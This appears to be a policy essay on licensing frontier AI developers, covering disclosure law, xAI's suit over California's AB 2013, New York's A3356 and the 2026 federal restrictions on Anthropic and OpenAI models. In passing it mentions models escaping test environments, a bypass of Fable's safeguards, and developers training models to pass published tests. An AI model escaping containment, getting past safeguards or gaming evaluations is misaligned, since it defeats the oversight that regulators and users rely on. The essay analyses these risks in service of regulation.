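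A disclosure requirement can be unlawful even if the answers are kept confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to confidential reports in which online businesses had to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring charities to disclose their major donors to California in confidence. The state had rarely used the names to start investigations, and had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. A company's owners have a weaker claim to anonymity than a charity's donors, but a licence form that asked a developer's non-profit parent to name its donors might face the same objection.

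The Ninth Circuit's ruling of 9 November 2026 on California's climate-disclosure laws is the best guide to which questions in an AI licence application courts might block. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court let the state require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court found that the state probably could not make them report emissions from suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of how climate change might affect their business. It regarded those assessments as predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. The decision was preliminary and split the judges 2–1. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have blocked the remaining emissions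 reports too.

By the same reasoning, a regulator could safely ask Halden AI how much computing it used, who owns the company and whether its models have escaped a test environment. A duty to publish its forecast of the next model's abilities would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the forecast is a prediction. A duty to file the forecast in confidence with a licensing regulator should be easier to defend, because the regulator needs it to decide whether training may begin, and a voluntary report would not be enough. Questions about a cloud supplier's security might face the same objection as questions about other companies' emissions, which the regulator could avoid by asking the supplier directly.

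None of these appeals-court rulings binds the federal courts in New York, which are in a different circuit. In 2001 the appeals court there applied *Zauderer* to uphold a Vermont rule that made manufacturers label lamps containing mercury, even though the rule was not aimed at preventing deception. That precedent should help New York defend factual disclosures, but it would offer less support for forecasts.

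### xAI's challenge to California

The first major test for AI is a lawsuit that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, filed on 29 December 2025 over California's AB 2013. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must address at least twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). In its complaint, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also argues that the law compels speech and is too vague.

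In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AB 2013 while xAI's challenge continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he treated the law as requiring disclosure directly to the public rather than reporting to the government. He still applied only intermediate scrutiny, because he considered the required training data summaries commercial speech.

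xAI appealed, and the judges heard the case on 18 November. They appeared sceptical of xAI's position and mentioned the rulings on drug prices and climate, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime. Even a win for California at this stage would settle only whether to suspend the law during the lawsuit.

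Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the transparency rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a firmer basis for challenging and delaying such laws. California and the groups supporting it want the more lenient standard. A win for xAI on its trade-secret or vagueness arguments could invalidate AB 2013, but would probably threaten other AI transparency laws less.

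New York's disclosure statement is much less vulnerable to legal challenge than its published safety reports, because the statement goes to a state office and contains only names, addresses and shareholdings. A court could strike down AB 2013 on fairly broad grounds and still leave § 1428 intact.

### Who should see each answer

In the table below, "shared" means that other regulators can see the answer if they have promised to protect it equally, and "regulator only" means that those regulators would also need a specific reason to see it. The table separates facts from predictions and final decisions from open ones, so some questions on the form appear in two rows.

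| Item in the application | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's names, licence status and conditions | Public | Customers and cloud companies need to know what the licence allows |
| Controllers and large institutional owners | Public | They can direct the developer, and outsiders may spot a missing name |
| Full ownership chart and individuals with small stakes | Shared | Other agencies can trace hidden links, but small investors keep their privacy |
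| Contract clauses that give suppliers power | Regulator only | They reveal prices and bargaining positions |
| Relevant affiliates and predecessors | Public | Former staff and customers can recognise a renamed company |
| Final refusals and revocations | Public, with reasons and the applicant's reply | An authority has made a finding that readers can judge |
| Withdrawn applications and open investigations | Shared | Other regulators can follow them up, but nobody has proved anything |
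| Names and duties of key people | Public for those who approve training or release; otherwise shared | The public should know who takes the main decisions |
| Key people's finances and family ties | Regulator only | A leak would help blackmailers and foreign intelligence services |
| Employers' references for key people | Shared | Another regulator may be vetting the same person |
| Computing used in finished training runs | Public | It is a fact that outsiders can compare with other evidence |
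| Planned computing and forecasts of ability | Regulator only | Rivals could exploit the plans, and forced publication of predictions is legally risky |
| Weight security | Regulator only, read at the developer's premises where possible | The description could guide a theft |
| Summary of safety-test results | Public | Users and researchers can question the decision to license the model |
| Dangerous-capability test questions and methods | Regulator only | They could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass |
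| Security and safety incidents | Shared at once; public summary after repairs | Other authorities can warn likely victims, but early details could help attackers |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Public | Companies such as Tarn need them to use the model properly |
| Contact details | Shared | Another authority may need to reach the developer in an emergency |

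## How regulators decide on what applicants disclose

Once a regulator has an applicant's answer, it must decide how the answer affects the application. Suppose Halden AI discloses that nine years ago a court convicted its head of safety of falsifying a test report at a medical-device company. The law could require the regulator to refuse the licence. It could instead presume that Halden AI is unfit unless the company shows otherwise, or leave the decision to the regulator's judgement.

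### Bars, presumptions and discretion

An automatic bar is the most predictable rule. An official cannot, as a favour, waive the coal-mining permit block for a company that controls a mine with an uncorrected violation. But legislators write a bar before seeing the cases it will apply to, and a bar on everyone with a misconduct record would exclude many people who would not offend again.

New Jersey's casino law disqualifies applicants with certain criminal convictions, but the bar becomes a presumption once a conviction is more than ten years old. The applicant can then get a licence by showing with "clear and convincing evidence" that the conviction should not count, a standard well above the usual civil test of more likely than not. Under a similar AI law, Halden AI could not get a licence this year unless it replaced its head of safety. In two years it could present evidence about her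 later work.

Nevada's gaming commission can deny an application "for any cause it deems reasonable". An AI regulator with that much discretion could consider that the head of safety had confessed, or that outside auditors now repeat her tests, but it could also consider matters unrelated to safety.

New York's A3356 uses all three rules. Under § 530, the secretary of state cannot license a system that inflicts physical or emotional harm on people without a law-enforcement or self-defence justification, unless the state uses or closely oversees it. Although this is worded as an automatic bar, officials would have a lot of discretion over when it applied, since it might cover a companion chatbot that upset a user. Under the same section, if the secretary orders a developer to stop work on a prohibited system, the law presumes that the developer's officers and directors know about the system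 unless they show otherwise. That is reasonable, since the order would normally inform them. Ordinary applications fall under a broad character test.

A frontier licensing law could also combine the rules. A bar would suit a deliberate lie in the application, and a presumption would suit cases where the regulator itself has found that a key person falsified safety evidence. The significance of most other answers depends too much on the circumstances for either rule to work.

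### Casino applicants and would-be lawyers

Nevada also puts the burden of proof on the casino applicant, so investigators who cannot trace an applicant's money do not have to prove that it came from crime. The statute describes the licence as a revocable privilege, and the courts cannot review a refusal. In 1976 the commission refused to license Frank Rosenthal, an executive at the Stardust casino, who had once pleaded no contest to conspiring to bribe a college basketball player. A trial judge found that the law gave the commission no proper standards, but the state's supreme court overturned the ruling in 1977.

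Putting the burden of proof on the applicant makes sense for facts that only the applicant can supply. If Halden AI's tests leave it unclear whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, Halden AI should have to do more testing, because it has the model and the regulator does not. The burden makes less sense for questions of character, since nobody can prove that they have never done anything dishonest.

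The Supreme Court set a limit on such judgements in *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957). New Mexico had refused to let Rudolph Schware take its bar examination because he had used false names, been arrested several times and belonged to the Communist Party until 1940. He had used the names in the 1930s, partly to get work from employers who discriminated against Jews, and none of the arrests had led to a conviction. The court held that any qualification must have a "rational connection" with an applicant's fitness to practise law, and that this evidence, most of it about 15 years old, did not show that Schware was unfit.

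In 1961, the US Supreme Court let California exclude a would-be lawyer because he had obstructed its inquiry by refusing to answer questions about Communist Party membership. An AI regulator could therefore probably refuse Halden AI a licence for leaving a relevant question blank, even if a truthful answer would not have justified refusal.

Under *Schware*, a regulator could easily justify counting a conviction for falsifying test results against a head of safety, but could not justify counting a director's old arrest at a protest. This limit is loose because courts generally accept economic regulation that has any rational basis. A regulator could not use an irrelevant fact, but it could still treat a relevant one harshly.

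### The character test in A3356

Under § 513, the secretary could refuse a licence if the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of the applicant or "any person associated with" it did not "command the confidence of the community". These qualities would also have to justify the belief that the business would operate honestly, fairly and efficiently. New York has long used similar wording for licensed lenders, where the main worry is that a lender will cheat its borrowers.

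In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) call a rule a regulatory mismatch if it does not address the harm that prompted it. They examine proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and argue that many also face technical and institutional obstacles. A3356's test is a mismatch if its purpose is to identify dangerous models, though it could still help the secretary decide which applicants to believe.

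The table shows what evidence could help, and how little of it an applicant would have to supply.

| Part of the test | Useful evidence | What the § 513 form provides |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Breaches of the bill's code of conduct, treatment of staff who raised concerns | Names and addresses of the ethics board |
| Experience | Earlier models, staff qualifications, past incidents | Names of principals and officers |
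| Character | Falsified tests, false statements to authorities, lost licences | The same names, with home addresses |
| General fitness | Security inspections, safety-test results, finances | Broad categories of use |
| Confidence of the community | Court findings, substantiated complaints | Nothing |

The burden of proof makes this gap more serious. Under A3356, once an application is complete, the secretary must issue the licence unless she finds the applicant unfit, so missing evidence counts in the applicant's favour. In Nevada it counts against the applicant. A secretary who relied on the form would rarely have grounds for refusal. But one who wanted to refuse a particular company could search its whole history for grounds, and that of its investors and suppliers if they count as "associated" with it.

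"Confidence of the community" is the riskiest phrase, because it could make a licensing decision depend on how popular the developer is. A developer might lose the community's confidence because of job losses or an unpopular data centre. A court would probably read the phrase together with honesty and competence, but the applicant would have to sue to find out whether it would.

If the secretary refused a licence under A3356, she would have to notify the applicant and return the licence fee, but the bill does not require her to give reasons. New York's general law on criminal records entitles a person with a conviction to written reasons, on request, if they are denied a licence. An individual with a criminal record who was refused under A3356 could therefore have a stronger right to an explanation than an individual without one.

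Under § 510, the secretary could ban from future licences anyone "involved in the development" of a system that its developer had wrongly failed to register. The wording sets no time limit and doesn't clearly require that the person knew the system was unregistered. On a literal reading, a junior engineer whose employer had ignored its lawyers could face a lifetime ban. The drafters could avoid this by limiting the power to people who decided not to register the system, and by letting them apply to have the ban lifted after a few years.

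### Executive Order 14409

The federal government had no licensing statute for AI in 2026, but it delayed or withdrew two developers' models. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump planned to sign an order on such models in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after prominent technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the version he signed on 2 June was narrower.

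*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the official text of the order, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners.

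Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks officials have treated its model unfairly cannot sue them for breaking the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers do not join. Developers that join may have to answer probing questions about architecture, training data and safety tests.

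### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to direct Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards for general use. It could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

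Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. This account comes from an interested party, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

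The directive was legally a licensing requirement. S&P Global (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use the models. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. Just Security says the department can privately tell a company it needs a licence, and has often done so for chips bound for China.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, one of the cited rules was a doubtful fit because it covers military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, whereas the letter restricted foreigners from all countries. The department also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology, which seems a closer fit. The dispute ended before a court had to decide the question.

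On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing an evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In return, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). It also said it would give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release.

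In OpenAI's case, the government made a request instead of issuing an order. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report from 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

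The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that it exempted American models whose weights anyone can download. If so, the framework leaves out the releases that a developer cannot take back. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could see it.

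The administration then relied on companies to regulate themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page accord that six companies signed on 29 September. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results. On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, but that the force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. As of December, developers would need federal permission for a release only under a power like the one Lutnick used in June.

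### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public can have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company's release while letting a rival his family had invested in go ahead. These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank concedes that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate.

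*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that developers have practical incentives to take part. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. A developer that stays out may also lose customers, because the government helps to choose the early partners.

The administration argues that it acted on a security risk with powers it already had. It feared that hostile users would bypass Fable's safeguards, and that a delay of weeks might let them do serious damage. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require such a review. Some secrecy is also defensible, because a published jailbreak would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a published benchmark. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and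 OpenAI waited 12 days for a broad release.

The government's approval worked like a licence for these two models. Anthropic could not lawfully serve foreign users without it, and OpenAI had just seen what might happen if it refused a request. It is less clear that every frontier release now needs approval.

The speed of the decisions and the need for secrecy do not explain why the government did not give Anthropic a confidential written account of its evidence or publish the general standard. Without a published standard, an applicant cannot know which answers matter. Halden AI might spend months documenting its security and then face a restriction because of a test it had never heard of. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set by statute.

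### Retaliation

A regulator with wide discretion can use a rule to punish conduct unrelated to that rule. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, had pressed insurers to stop working with it because it supported gun rights. She had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they helped. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment.

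DIGIT belongs to the same department. A regulator of AI developers would have similar leverage, because a long application almost always contains some mistake that an official could overlook or pursue. *Vullo* prohibits such threats, but they can still be hard to punish. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

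Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, so both its critics and its supporters looked for a connection to the June directive. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials had a general concern about cyber abilities. Anthropic received a harsher order, but Bove cites a report that the company had first declined to withdraw Fable voluntarily. None of this rules out retaliation. Written reasons for both decisions would have made it much easier to tell whether officials had applied the same standard to both companies.

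### Incumbents and entry costs

Large developers can shape a licensing regime in their favour by supplying expertise that the regulator lacks. Anthropic said that internal and outside teams had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared score for the severity of jailbreaks. Both efforts are useful for safety, but if a regulator made that much testing or that score a condition of a licence, newcomers would have to meet a standard that their competitors had designed around their own budgets.

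Under A3356, four members of the advisory council would come from AI companies, and the council would recommend whether to grant each licence. Because the council's recommendations are not binding, the bill's conflict-of-interest rule for officials might not cover its members. If it doesn't, an executive could advise the state on a rival's application. The bill should exclude council members from cases that affect their employers.

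Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". His warning gives regulators good reason to examine who benefits from each application question, but it does not justify ignoring developers' technical advice. A regulator can publish draft questions, invite comments from small companies and outside researchers, and accept any method that gives equally good evidence.

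For a frontier developer, the cost of waiting is probably a bigger obstacle than the paperwork. Halden AI's 90-day run on 50,000 chips uses 108 million chip-hours, which cost $216 million at $2 an hour. A $2 million application would add less than 1% to that. If the chips sat idle for 30 days while Halden AI waited for a decision, it would lose $72 million. Google could use the chips for other work in the meantime, but a start-up might not be able to.

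A high computing threshold protects most small companies from both costs. A3356 has no such threshold. It would scale fees to a company's size and risk, but it would require even a five-person start-up to have a full ethics board.

### Reasons, deadlines, proof and review

The table compares the protections that applicants and developers get under each procedure.

| Procedure | Written reasons | Time limit | Who must prove the case | Court review |
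|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada casino licence | Yes, for a refusal | 120 days after investigators make their recommendation | Applicant | None for a refusal |
| A3356, first application | Not required | None | Secretary, to refuse | Not in the bill, but available under general state law |
| A3356, change to source code | Yes, for a refusal | 30 business days, or 60 with an extension | Not stated | Same as above |
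| Export controls of June 2026 | No specific details, according to Anthropic | None | No burden on the government | Very limited |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order, July 2026 version | Yes | Order expires after 45 or 90 days | Secretary of Commerce | Federal courts in Washington |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Government applies to a judge | Not specified in news reports | Government | Before any suspension |

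A3356 gives better protection to a licensee changing its software than to a company applying for its first licence. If the secretary rejects a change, she must give reasons and explain how to get it approved. If she misses the deadline, the change counts as approved. A first-time applicant can appeal only to the same department before going to court.

Automatically approving a frontier model when the regulator misses its deadline is dangerous, because an understaffed regulator could license a model it hasn't finished reviewing. A safer remedy would be to let the applicant demand a hearing and to refund its fee.

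The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the most detailed safeguards. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days, and the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

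Each order would state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Even so, a provisional order followed by a final one could stop a model for 135 days without renewal, more than seven times as long as the controls on Fable.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. According to Anthropic, the flaws that Fable found were far below that level. But the department could repeat its June directive by citing a different ground, such as the risk that foreigners would misuse the model.

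Anthropic's draft closes this gap by barring any other federal agency from halting a model on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays a Politico report. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt one, even in an emergency. Anthropic has an interest in making suspensions difficult, and a judge might need days to understand a technical dispute while the model stayed in use. Letting the department act at once, but requiring it to go to court within a few days, would deal with both problems.

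The Constitution might require something similar. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove there that it can ban the film. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. If it does, a licensing process with no deadline for decisions, such as A3356's, would be especially vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

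A regulator can rely on secret evidence and still give an applicant a fair hearing. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. An AI regulator could give applicants the same opportunity and let a judge read the classified evidence in private. Under that procedure, Anthropic could have answered the government's evidence directly in June instead of inferring it from a demonstration and conversations with officials.
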